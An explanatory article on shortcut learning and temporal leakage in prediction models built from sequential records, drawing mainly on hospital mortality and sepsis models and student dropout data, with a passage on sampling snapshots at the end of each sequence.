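# Shortcut learning from late features in sequence data: why a model trained only on final observations can ignore earlier data

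## Sequences, snapshots, leakage and shortcuts

Shortcut learning from late features is a fault in prediction models that use records built up over time, such as hospital stays, student activity logs or text that a computer generates word by word. Developers often train such a model on one observation per record, taken at or near the end. If a feature that almost reveals the outcome appears only at that stage, the model can come to depend on it and then predict badly when used earlier in a record.

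Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will die during their stay. Its developers train a model to identify the past stays that ended in death, using only the test results, drugs and orders in the chart at the last entry of each stay. By then, many of the dying patients have an order for palliative care (care aimed at comfort rather than cure), and few of the others do, so the model learns to predict death from the order. When doctors use the model on the first day of new stays, almost no patients have such an order, so it gives almost all of them a low risk.

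The hospital is fictional, but real models show the same pattern. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the billing code for palliative care was among the strongest predictors in models of hospital death. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* concludes that, for forecasts at admission, developers have to leave out codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders because these belong to the care of people who are already dying.

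### The parts of the problem

A *sequence* is the time-ordered record of one case from start to end, such as the record of a hospital stay from Monday to Saturday. A *prefix* is the part of a sequence from the start to some moment, such as everything in the chart from Monday's admission to Tuesday noon. A *snapshot* is what the record shows at one moment, formatted as a single input for the model. A snapshot from Tuesday might contain the patient's age (71), the latest heart rate (104), and the facts that antibiotics are running and there is no palliative-care order. The *final snapshot* is the one at or just before the end of the sequence or the outcome.

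The *label* is the answer the model should give, here 1 if the patient died during the stay and 0 otherwise. Every snapshot of a stay has the same label. The *prediction time* is the moment when a model in use receives a request for a prediction. A stay may have one prediction time, such as 24 hours after admission, or many. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how hospital software triggers these requests, either on a schedule (every 24 hours, for instance) or after an event such as a new laboratory result.

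*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which deals with predicting students' outcomes from the logs of online learning platforms, gives the prefix in set notation:

$$\mathcal{R}_i^{(\leq t)} = \{ r \in \mathcal{R}_i : \tau(r) \leq t \}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the set of all records for case $i$, $\tau(r)$ is the time of record $r$, and $t$ is the cutoff. A snapshot is $x_i^{(t)} = \phi(\mathcal{R}_i^{(\leq t)})$, where $\phi$ is a fixed rule for turning records into features, such as "take the latest heart rate".

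AUROC and calibration are two measures of a model's quality. *AUROC* is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (a patient who died) above a random negative one (a survivor), with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and two survivors had 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should die. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated.

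The hospital's model fails on both, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stays end in death. At the final snapshot, 80 of the 100 patients who die and 5 of the 900 survivors have a palliative-care order. In the extreme case, the model checks only for this order. It assigns a risk of 94% to patients who have one (80 of 85 died) and about 2% to those who don't (20 of 915 died). On final snapshots, the model is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.90. On day one, only two patients have an order, and both later die. The model assigns a 2% risk to the other 998, but 98 of them, nearly 10%, later die. Its AUROC is now 0.51.

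### Leakage

One explanation for a result like this is leakage, in which developers give the model information it should never have had. Kaufman and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". They had encountered it in their own industrial projects, and it had recently caused controversy in several public competitions, where a leak can decide who wins. Whether information is legitimate depends on what the model is for, so Kaufman and colleagues wanted modellers to state their goal explicitly first. Their remedy was careful data management followed by "learn-predict separation", which means keeping the material a model learns from separate from the cases it has to predict.

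For records that unfold over time, the goal includes the time at which the prediction is made. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a leak as information in the training data that would not be there when the model is applied. Extending this to test data, we can define leakage as the use, in training or testing, of information that would not be available at the prediction time. One can check for leakage by comparing the prediction time with the time each piece of information became available.

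Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage more broadly, as any spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from data collection, sampling or preprocessing. They gathered reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields, and sorted the errors into eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart: having no test set, preprocessing the two sets together, selecting features on both, or leaving duplicates across the two. A fifth is the use of features that the model should not have. In the remaining three, the test set doesn't represent the cases that the scientific claim is about, because it comes from the wrong dates, shares people or units with the training set, or is biased in some other way.

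Only one of the eight has time in its name, and it is mostly beside the point here. "Temporal leakage", as Kapoor and Narayanan use the term, concerns the dates of whole datasets: if a model is supposed to predict the future, nobody should train it on data from 2020 and test it on data from 2018. The fictional hospital could respect that rule scrupulously, training on older stays and testing on newer ones, and end up with the same useless model. (Terminology varies. Albu and colleagues use "temporal leak" for any use of future data to predict past events, which also covers mistakes inside a single stay.)

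Timing within a sequence matters for two of the other types of leakage, the first of which is illegitimate features. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The model wouldn't have that information for a new patient, and if it did, the prediction would be trivial. *REFORMS* (2023), which sets reporting standards for science that relies on machine learning, gives a commercial example, a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic that used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the feature partly reflects a suspicion they already have. It isn't enough, though, for a feature to be available at prediction time. Lasko and colleagues point out that fever and a racing heart can precede the formal label of sepsis when the diagnosis is already clinically obvious, and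 a model that fires only then is less useful. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that judging legitimacy takes domain knowledge, and they don't subdivide this type.

The other is sampling bias. Their examples concern places and people, such as a study of autism prediction that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The description also fits the choice of time points. If doctors will consult a model every day, a test set containing only final snapshots is a biased sample of the times they will use it.

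Developers who know the cutoff can still leak later data across it by processing the data in the wrong order. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* therefore requires truncation before any aggregation or transformation. For example, if a developer averages a student's weekly logins over the whole term and then keeps only the rows up to week three, each row still contains an average that depends on weeks four to twelve. Corrections cause a similar problem. If a laboratory revises Monday's blood result on Thursday and the database stores the new value under Monday's date, a filter for data up to Monday will keep a value that nobody had until Thursday.

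### Shortcuts

Research on shortcut learning studies which rule a model learns from its data, a separate question from whether the data contain a leak. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that pass the standard test but fail a harder one. The standard test uses data from the same distribution as the training set, which developers usually arrange by splitting their data at random. The harder test uses data that differ systematically from the training set, usually called out-of-distribution data.

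Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer predicted the answer, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use position. Three rules would have fitted the training pictures: shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People expect the network to learn shape, but nothing in the training data favours shape over the other two.

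The same paper includes a medical example. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a hospital-specific metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia is more common in some hospitals than in others, so identifying the hospital was enough for a reasonable score. The phenomenon is much older than deep learning and has gone by other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's body language.

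Lasko and colleagues dislike the word "shortcut" because it suggests cheating. They argue that an algorithm cannot distinguish patterns of disease from patterns of hospital routine and uses whatever predicts the outcome. Human experts also use both. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered the film and why. The objection is fair, especially for the palliative-care order, which is excellent evidence about whether a patient will die. But such evidence helps only if it will still be available when the model is used.

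A recent formal definition puts the question in just those terms. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part. With $y$ for the target, and with one distribution of data for training and another for deployment, the two parts satisfy

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

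where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". During training, then, the spurious part contains information about the target that the core part lacks, and in deployment it contains none. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on the spurious part.

In their own application, they predict how often one optimisation algorithm will beat another on a mathematical problem, using numerical features of the problem. Both algorithms respond only to the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without reordering them doesn't change how often each algorithm wins, but it changes many of the features. A model using all the features scored an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems (R² measures how much of the variation in the target the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect). On the stretched problems it scored 0.23. A second model, using only features that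 stretching doesn't change, scored 0.45 on both. Anyone who chose between the models by their scores on the original problems would have picked the worse one for the stretched problems.

### Where the two ideas meet

The split between core and spurious parts also applies to the hospital example, with little change. Let $y$ be death during the stay, let the core part be vital signs and test results, and let the spurious part be whether there is a palliative-care order. The training distribution consists of final snapshots, and the deployment distribution consists of first-day snapshots. At the end of a stay, the order adds information to the vital signs because it records a judgement that the measurements only partly contain. On the first day, nearly every patient has the same value, "no order", so the feature provides almost no information. The second condition therefore nearly holds. The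 exceptions in the invented figures are two patients who had an order on day one, for whom it was informative.

The order is a *late feature*, meaning a feature that is absent or uninformative for most of the sequence and becomes highly predictive near the end. It is not spurious in itself. If doctors only ran the model at the end of a stay, the two distributions would coincide and the order would be a genuine predictor, though not a very helpful one. The metal token on the X-ray, by contrast, never had anything to do with the patient's lungs. A late feature also causes errors when it is missing. The model has learned that no order means a low risk, which was true of final snapshots, so it assigns a 2% risk to patients who are dying at a rate of nearly 10%.

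Leakage is a fault in the data and a shortcut is a rule that the model learns, so either can occur without the other. *REFORMS* gives normalising the training and test data together as an example of leakage. This lets information about the test set into training and may inflate the score, but the rule that the model learns can still be sound. In the stars and moons example, the rule is a shortcut but nothing has leaked, because the position is in every picture at prediction time. Whether the pneumonia study involves leakage depends on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues treat it as a shortcut, while Kapoor and Narayanan list it under leakage through sampling bias. It involves no leakage by the narrower test of what is available at prediction time, because the token is on the scan when the doctor wants an answer.

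Whether the hospital's model has a leak depends on what its developers promised. If they promised only a first-day forecast, it does, because the training data for a Monday prediction should not include Saturday's order. If they promised a new prediction every 24 hours throughout the stay, Saturday noon is a valid prediction time, and the snapshot should include an order that a doctor entered at ten that morning. Each snapshot then uses only records up to its own time, which is all that the condition in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* requires. The model would still be nearly useless on Monday, but a timestamp check would find no problem, and the model would score an AUROC of about 0.90 on final snapshots from other stays.

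## Three ways a feature comes to appear only near the end

Suppose a woman enters hospital on Monday and dies on Saturday. On Friday her blood pressure drops and her kidneys start to fail. On Saturday morning her doctors conclude that more treatment won't save her and enter a palliative-care order. A week later, a billing coder reads her chart and adds the diagnostic code for palliative care. If a research database files that code under her stay without a date, her final snapshot will contain the low blood pressure, the order and the code, and a model can use any of them to predict her death.

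The three features are late for different reasons and call for different remedies. The code didn't exist while she was alive, so developers have to remove it. The order existed before she died, but it records what her doctors had already concluded, so whether it belongs in the model depends on who will use the prediction. The drop in blood pressure is a real sign of decline, so developers should keep it and find a way to make the model learn from the days before Friday as well.

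### Records written after the outcome

The clearest measurements concern diagnostic billing codes, known as ICD (International Classification of Diseases) codes. Hospital staff can revise these codes during a stay and finalise them only after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. Early in the stay, staff could have entered only the code for abdominal pain, but the finished record has codes for everything that followed.

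To see how much such codes reveal, they trained models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and two models built from decision trees reached 0.971 and 0.973. These scores were higher than those of published models that had used the same database and many more kinds of information.

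The codes with the most weight in the logistic regression explain the result. Ramadan and colleagues report an odds ratio for each code, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of death when the other codes stay the same. Bleeding around the brain with deep coma had an odds ratio of 390, cardiac arrest 220, brain death 113 and palliative care 98. An odds ratio of 98 would raise a 1% risk of death to about 50%. The estimate for deep coma is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 5,284, while the interval for palliative care is fairly tight, at 83 to 116. The tree-based models relied on similar information. One ranked palliative care first and do-not-resuscitate status second, and the other ranked do-not-resuscitate status first.

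Some codes were less obviously connected to the outcome. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important feature in one of the tree-based models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may indicate a low risk of death. If they are right, removing only the alarming codes, such as brain death, would not fully solve the problem.

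Ramadan and colleagues tested the models on admissions later than those in the training data, and only on patients who did not appear in that data. This did not expose the problem, because the test records contained the same after-the-fact codes.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.976 comes from hindsight. Some codes describe chronic conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors would have known about on the first day, and MIMIC-IV has no time stamps that would let anyone score the models on early codes alone. Still, it is hard to believe that a model with no vital signs or test results could predict death so well without hindsight.

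To check how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues collected 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with the most cited from each year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happens during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that stay's diagnostic codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this. Ramadan and colleagues recorded only whether a study used the codes, so it is unknown how much each of the 37 models depended on them. They suspect the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, where documentation is often worse, but they could not test this.

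Developers can remove late records by keeping only what the system had stored by the prediction time, but this is difficult because many dates in a medical record refer to something other than storage time. For example, hospitals in the United States mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but coders add this mark after they have assigned the codes, so it doesn't make a diagnosis safe to use in a first-day prediction. A patient admitted on Monday may already have had the disease, but nobody may have known about it until Thursday, or written the code until the following week. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend filtering by the time the record system stored each item. Where no storage time exists, developers can use codes from earlier admissions instead, provided that nobody has since edited them in a dispute over payment.

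### Traces of someone who already knows

An antibiotic order passes the storage-time test because the system stores it as soon as a doctor enters it. But a model that predicts infection from the order is using the doctor's own suspicion to tell the doctor what they already suspect.

Patients can start treatment for a disease before a database first records it. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised the model from the previous section for using blood-pressure drugs to predict new cases of high blood pressure. The model had scored very well even on unseen data from the following year, but patients in those data were taking the drugs too.

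The same mechanism can occur outside medicine. A bank's fraud model, for example, might learn to rely on a note that an investigator has opened a case. Every such feature arises because a person noticed something and acted on it before the outcome was officially recorded.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a good condition for measuring the effect. Doctors often start treating it before the patient meets the formal criteria, and the record system notes the time of each order. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used these times to evaluate the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which scored each patient every 20 minutes. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before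 a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier.

When Kamran and colleagues included all scores up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. This figure is inflated because many of the scores came after the patient had already met the criteria for sepsis. With only the scores from before that moment, the AUROC was 0.62. They then also discarded every score that came after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis). The AUROC fell to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had flagged 38% of sepsis cases before the patient met the criteria but only 20% before the first of these orders.

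The last cut-off matters so much because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The AUROC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.53 when only blood cultures set the cut-off and 0.61 when only fluids did. Kamran and colleagues point out that doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the model's predictions may have reflected that suspicion.

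The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 could also have occurred because prediction is harder earlier in a stay, when a model has less data. For patients with sepsis, the record contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first telltale order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. If the simple model is a fair guide, more than half of the Epic model's loss came from predicting earlier, and the rest from depending on clinicians' decisions. That split is rough because the two models differed in other ways too.

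The scoring method may also have made both models look worse than they were. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. Patients without sepsis never meet the criteria, so their highest scores presumably come from the entire stay, and a longer stay offers more chances for a high score. The comparison between the two models is therefore more informative than the exact value of 0.47.

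Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, and it performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Moving the cut-off to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the range to 0.80 to 0.90, and no site lost more than about 0.03. The new version also outperformed the old one on the same patients, including before clinicians had acted, so different hospitals or definitions can't explain all of the improvement.

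These figures exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine test, so patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour without that result had no usable score. The model also raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

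In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing clinicians the scores. Sepsis-3, one of the three definitions of sepsis they used, combines signs of organ damage with evidence that doctors suspected an infection, namely a culture and antibiotics. Under this definition, the AUROC was 0.89. It didn't fall when they kept only scores from before the orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

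The difference probably depends largely on how they timed the start of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, they placed it at the first qualifying culture or dose of antibiotics. Nearly all scores from before the start of sepsis therefore also came from before those orders, so excluding scores from after the orders removed little more. A lactate order isn't part of the definition and can come earlier. The other results fit this explanation. When abnormal vital signs and organ damage defined the start instead, the AUROC did fall slightly with the cut-off at the order for cultures or antibiotics.

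| Model and setting | Definition of sepsis | AUROC before criteria met | AUROC before clinicians act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Epic model, Michigan (Kamran and colleagues) | Combination of two US government definitions | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Simple model without orders, Michigan (Kamran and colleagues) | Same combination | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Second Epic model, four health systems (Wong and colleagues) | Sepsis-3 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |
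| Second Epic model, Mass General Brigham (Dutta and colleagues) | Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | No fall before cultures or antibiotics; 0.75 before lactate |

Dutta and colleagues write in their discussion that they found no significant degradation under any of the three definitions, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 0.89 to 0.75. But another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 with the same lactate cut-off. This measure depends on how common sepsis is among the patients, so the cut-off may have changed which patients remained in the comparison as well as how early the model had to predict.

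Wong and colleagues also used Sepsis-3, which they acknowledge restricts the analysis to patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis every doctor missed doesn't count as a case, although a warning would be most valuable for that patient. Since the model was already sending alerts at their four sites, some of the orders that define sepsis may have been responses to the model itself. Dutta and colleagues avoided this second problem by keeping the scores hidden.

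The three evaluations support a narrower conclusion than the fall to 0.47 alone suggests. The first Epic model was of little use before clinicians acted, partly because it depended on their actions. The second version gives useful warnings before cultures and antibiotics, but it is still unclear how much it depends on earlier signs of clinicians' suspicion, such as a lactate order.

### Genuine change just before the event

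Some features become informative late because the case itself changes late. A patient's blood pressure falls as the circulation fails, just as a machine may vibrate more as a bearing wears out. These measurements are available at prediction time and change whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so they involve no leakage. In the last hours, they can be the information a doctor needs.

A model trained only on final observations can learn a threshold that is of little use on earlier data. Suppose that in their final snapshots, patients who die have an average systolic blood pressure of 85, and survivors about to go home have an average of 125. A threshold of 100 will separate the two groups well. On the first day, the averages might be 118 and 124, with nearly everyone above the threshold. The first-day readings still contain some information, but a threshold of 100 can't extract it.

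Wong and colleagues found that the model was better at recognising sepsis that was about to begin than sepsis that began later in the stay. Besides scoring whole visits, they checked whether sepsis began within four hours of each prediction, within 12 hours, or at any later point in the stay. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the AUROC was 0.86 for four hours, 0.84 for 12 hours and 0.76 for the rest of the stay. At Michigan the decline was smaller, from 0.75 to 0.72.

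Part of this gradient may come from clinicians' actions, however, because the second Epic model takes drugs and procedures as inputs along with vital signs and laboratory results. The simple model that Kamran and colleagues built is closer to a measure of physical change, and its result also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But even that model doesn't fully separate physical change from clinicians' actions, because a nursing score is partly a nurse's judgement, and a worried nurse may well measure a patient's blood pressure more often.

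Physical decline and clinicians' reactions to it also tend to happen at the same time, so removing the data on one can remove the data on the other. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on the use of clinical notes in intensive care, discusses models that predict death from the notes' wording. Notes from a patient's last day may mention comfort care, family meetings or support for the bereaved. The paper argues that this language results from a decision doctors have already made, and that a model that detects it has learned nothing anyone could act on. It recommends that researchers repeat their analyses without the last 24 and 48 hours of each admission. But it also calls this truncation "a blunt instrument", because some of the most meaningful signals are likely to appear in the last day or two of a fatal illness.

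For this reason, deleting the end of every sequence is a poor general remedy. It would remove the palliative-care order but also leave the model with no examples of the final decline, which it may have to recognise in use. Blood pressure in the last hours is a good predictor when the prediction is made in those hours. The model also needs training on earlier snapshots of the same patients.

### Features that reveal the end indirectly

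A model can also often learn that a sequence is at its end from the length of the record, even if no single event marks the end. Lasko and colleagues describe a common way of building a training set, in which developers use the record from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, and from admission to discharge for the others. Time since admission then becomes a clue to the label, as does anything that typically happens shortly before discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator.

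The Michigan data give an idea of how strong this clue could be. Among patients with sepsis, three-quarters met the criteria within 37 hours of admission. Among patients without it, three-quarters stayed for at least 52 hours. If someone trained a model on these patients in the way that Lasko and colleagues describe, taking one snapshot at the onset of sepsis or at discharge, a rule that looked only at the clock could classify at least three-quarters of each group correctly. It would treat any snapshot from the first 45 hours or so as sepsis. In use, it would raise the alarm for every patient who had just arrived. (Kamran and colleagues did not train a model this way; the example only borrows their figures.)

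The number of events so far works in much the same way as the clock, since longer stays produce more test results, notes and drug doses. Counts are dangerous in another way as well, because developers can easily compute them over the wrong period. In the notation of the previous section, the number of records that exist at time $t$ is

$$n_i(t) = \left|\mathcal{R}_i^{(\leq t)}\right|$$

where the bars mean "the number of items in". The total over the whole record is $|\mathcal{R}_i|$. Anyone can compute $n_i(t)$ at time $t$, but nobody can know $|\mathcal{R}_i|$ until the sequence has ended. In a finished database, the total is often the easier of the two to obtain.

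*A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics* (Paz, 2025) examines dropout using the records of 1,343 civil engineering students at a public university in Argentina, 57% of whom left without a degree. It lists several features that developers should not use for early warnings. One is the total number of terms in which a student enrolled, which is almost equivalent to the outcome. A student who leaves after three terms has a total of three, while a graduate of a long degree programme has many more. At the end of the second term, when a warning might help, both have been enrolled for two terms, so the feature doesn't distinguish them.

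Other totals and averages in the list are harder to notice. A final grade average includes courses the student had not yet taken when the prediction was supposedly made. If a developer computes the longest run of inactive terms over the whole record, it includes the terms after the student left. Paz also warns against using the difference between the expected and actual time to finish, which nobody can calculate until the student finishes.

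Most of these features can be redefined to exclude later data. Paz sets a cut-off a year and a half after enrolment and computes every feature from the records up to that point. For example, "failed courses" becomes "courses failed by the cut-off". Paz also lists whether each feature is available in time, but doesn't measure how much each faulty feature would inflate a model's score, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of the size of the problem.

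A cut-off removes totals that include future data, but it doesn't remove information about timing. If developers choose each case's cut-off by counting back from its outcome, $n_i(t)$ is correct for every snapshot, but a model can still use it to infer how they chose $t$.

The tests a doctor orders are another indirect trace, one that reflects the doctor's suspicion. After a lactate test, the record contains both the result and the fact that someone ordered it, so even a normal result can raise the predicted risk. Lasko and colleagues explain that doctors often measure something because they suspect it will be abnormal, so patients with a measurement differ systematically from patients without one. Statisticians call this informative presence when they look at the measurements that exist and informative missingness when they look at the ones that don't.

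Developers can let this information in without creating a feature called "lactate ordered". Many models built from decision trees accept gaps in the data and can treat "no value" as a separate category. Dutta and colleagues left nearly all missing values unfilled in their setup of the second Epic model. This design is reasonable, and a missing test can be useful evidence. But the inputs may still reflect doctors' suspicions after the list of orders is removed.

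Albu and colleagues note that the tests in a patient's record depend on hospital procedures as well as on the patient's condition. If one hospital measures lactate in everyone who arrives with a fever and another only in patients who look seriously ill, a lactate order is much stronger evidence of serious illness at the second hospital. Lasko and colleagues add that a model that uses these ordering decisions as inputs can create a feedback loop, for example when its alerts lead doctors to order more of the tests that raise its scores.

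### Why a time-stamp rule is not enough

Davis and colleagues (2024) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that the usual advice for avoiding leakage, never to use information from after the prediction time, is too simple for clinical models. They call this advice the "no time machine rule" and propose that developers also consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions, which roughly mean when the model makes its predictions, from whose point of view, and for which patients. The framework treats some leakage as appropriate, so the same feature can be acceptable in one model and a mistake in another.

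A feature that appears late can be legitimate if it is known when the model makes its prediction. *Predicting 12-month functional outcome in Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a 2026 study of a disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves, used events from the hospital stay to predict how well patients would function a year later. The inputs included whether a patient had needed a ventilator and how severe the disability had been at its worst. These are unknown at admission, but the model makes its prediction at discharge, to help plan rehabilitation, and by then they are known. The study states that its model is not suitable for predictions at admission. Albu and colleagues make the related point that when a model predicts readmission at the end of a hospital stay, mistakes about the order of events within the stay matter less.

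When a model runs every 15 or 20 minutes, almost every late feature is available for some of its predictions, so timing is much less help in deciding whether the model should use a feature. It then matters who receives the prediction. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00 and a sepsis alert follows at 10:15. The doctor learns nothing from the alert, but a nurse who coordinates intensive-care beds for the whole hospital and hasn't read the chart might. The model's dependence on the order could be an advantage for that nurse, because the alerts put what individual doctors already suspect into one list.

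The choice of patients matters for a similar reason. If a sepsis model is meant to find people whom doctors have missed, it is mostly not for patients already on antibiotics. If the evaluation includes those patients, accurate scores for them can hide the model's failure on everyone else, even if every time stamp is correct.

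## How sampling at the end of the sequence separates training from use

Even when every feature in a snapshot is legitimate, developers have to choose which moments of each sequence the model will learn from. In *outcome-aligned sampling*, they count back from the outcome or the end of the sequence, for example by taking each patient's chart as it stood 24 hours before death or discharge. In *outcome-independent sampling*, they follow a rule that doesn't require knowing the outcome, such as taking one snapshot every 12 hours from admission. Only outcome-independent sampling is possible once the model is in use, because the outcome isn't known yet.

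Counting back from an event to select training data is harmless if the event's date is the same for everyone and known in advance. A university can train a dropout model on student logs from four weeks before the final exam, because it knows when to run the model on new students. If it trains on logs from four weeks before each student dropped out, it can't run the model at the matching time, because it doesn't know in advance when a student will drop out.

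### Two distributions from the same patients

Let $T_i$ be the time at which sequence $i$ ends, and $y_i$ its label. If developers train on final snapshots, the training distribution is

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) = \Pr\left(x_i^{(T_i)} = x,\; y_i = y\right)$$

This is the share of cases that have features $x$ at their own end, and label $y$. In use, the user sets the times. If a share $q(t)$ of all predictions takes place at time $t$ after admission, the distribution is

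$$P_{\text{use}}(x, y) = \sum_t q(t)\, \Pr\left(x_i^{(t)} = x,\; y_i = y \mid T_i \geq t\right)$$

The condition $T_i \geq t$ is there because the model can only score patients who are still in hospital.

In the fictional hospital from the first section, patients with no palliative-care order at the final snapshot had about a 2% risk of death, while those with no order on day one had a risk of nearly 10%. The hospital had the same patients, outcomes and way of recording orders both times.

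So the trouble isn't just that some feature values are rarer early on. The same value also implies a different risk. Adding the time since admission to the features doesn't fix this. With that feature included, a model trained on final snapshots estimates

$$\Pr\left(y = 1 \mid x^{(t)} = x,\; T = t\right)$$

while the doctor needs

$$\Pr\left(y = 1 \mid x^{(t)} = x,\; T \geq t\right)$$

The model estimates the risk among patients whose stay ends now, but the doctor needs the risk among all patients still admitted. For day one, the training data contain only patients who died or went home that day, and someone well enough to go home within hours is a poor guide to someone who will stay for a week. Taking every snapshot six hours before the end doesn't help, because the model then estimates the risk among patients whose stay ends in exactly six hours ($T = t + 6$), and nobody can check that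 condition at time $t$.

The hospital can't use the model only on final snapshots, because it doesn't know which snapshot is the last until the patient dies or leaves. Stewart, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *NPRL*, make this objection to sepsis models that learn from snapshots at a fixed interval before onset. Because clinicians don't know when sepsis will begin, they would have to run such a model very often, perhaps every hour, to avoid missing the right moment. Most of its predictions would then fall at moments unlike any in its training data. A school knows in advance when a term will end, so it could wait until then to use the model, but by then a warning is of little use.

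Testing on randomly held-out cases doesn't reveal any of this. If developers took all the snapshots at the end of the sequences, the test set has the same fault as the training set, so the score accurately estimates performance under $P_{\text{train}}$. A bigger test set only makes that estimate more precise.

Testing at another institution doesn't necessarily help either. Xie, Puttock and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, predicted asthma attacks in adults with mild asthma, using the same predictors and the same kind of neural network under two sampling schemes. In one, each patient's record stopped at a randomly chosen asthma visit, and the model predicted attacks over the following year. In the other, aligned scheme, the record stopped at the attack itself or, for patients without one, at a date taken from a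 patient who had one. The AUROC was 0.70 for the random visits and 0.85 for the aligned records. The results were similar in a second health system, at 0.71 and 0.85. But Xie and colleagues had sampled the second system's records in the same aligned way, so the agreement doesn't prove that the 0.85 is robust. They didn't test the aligned model on random visits, so we don't know how much of its advantage would remain there.

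### A direct test in intensive care

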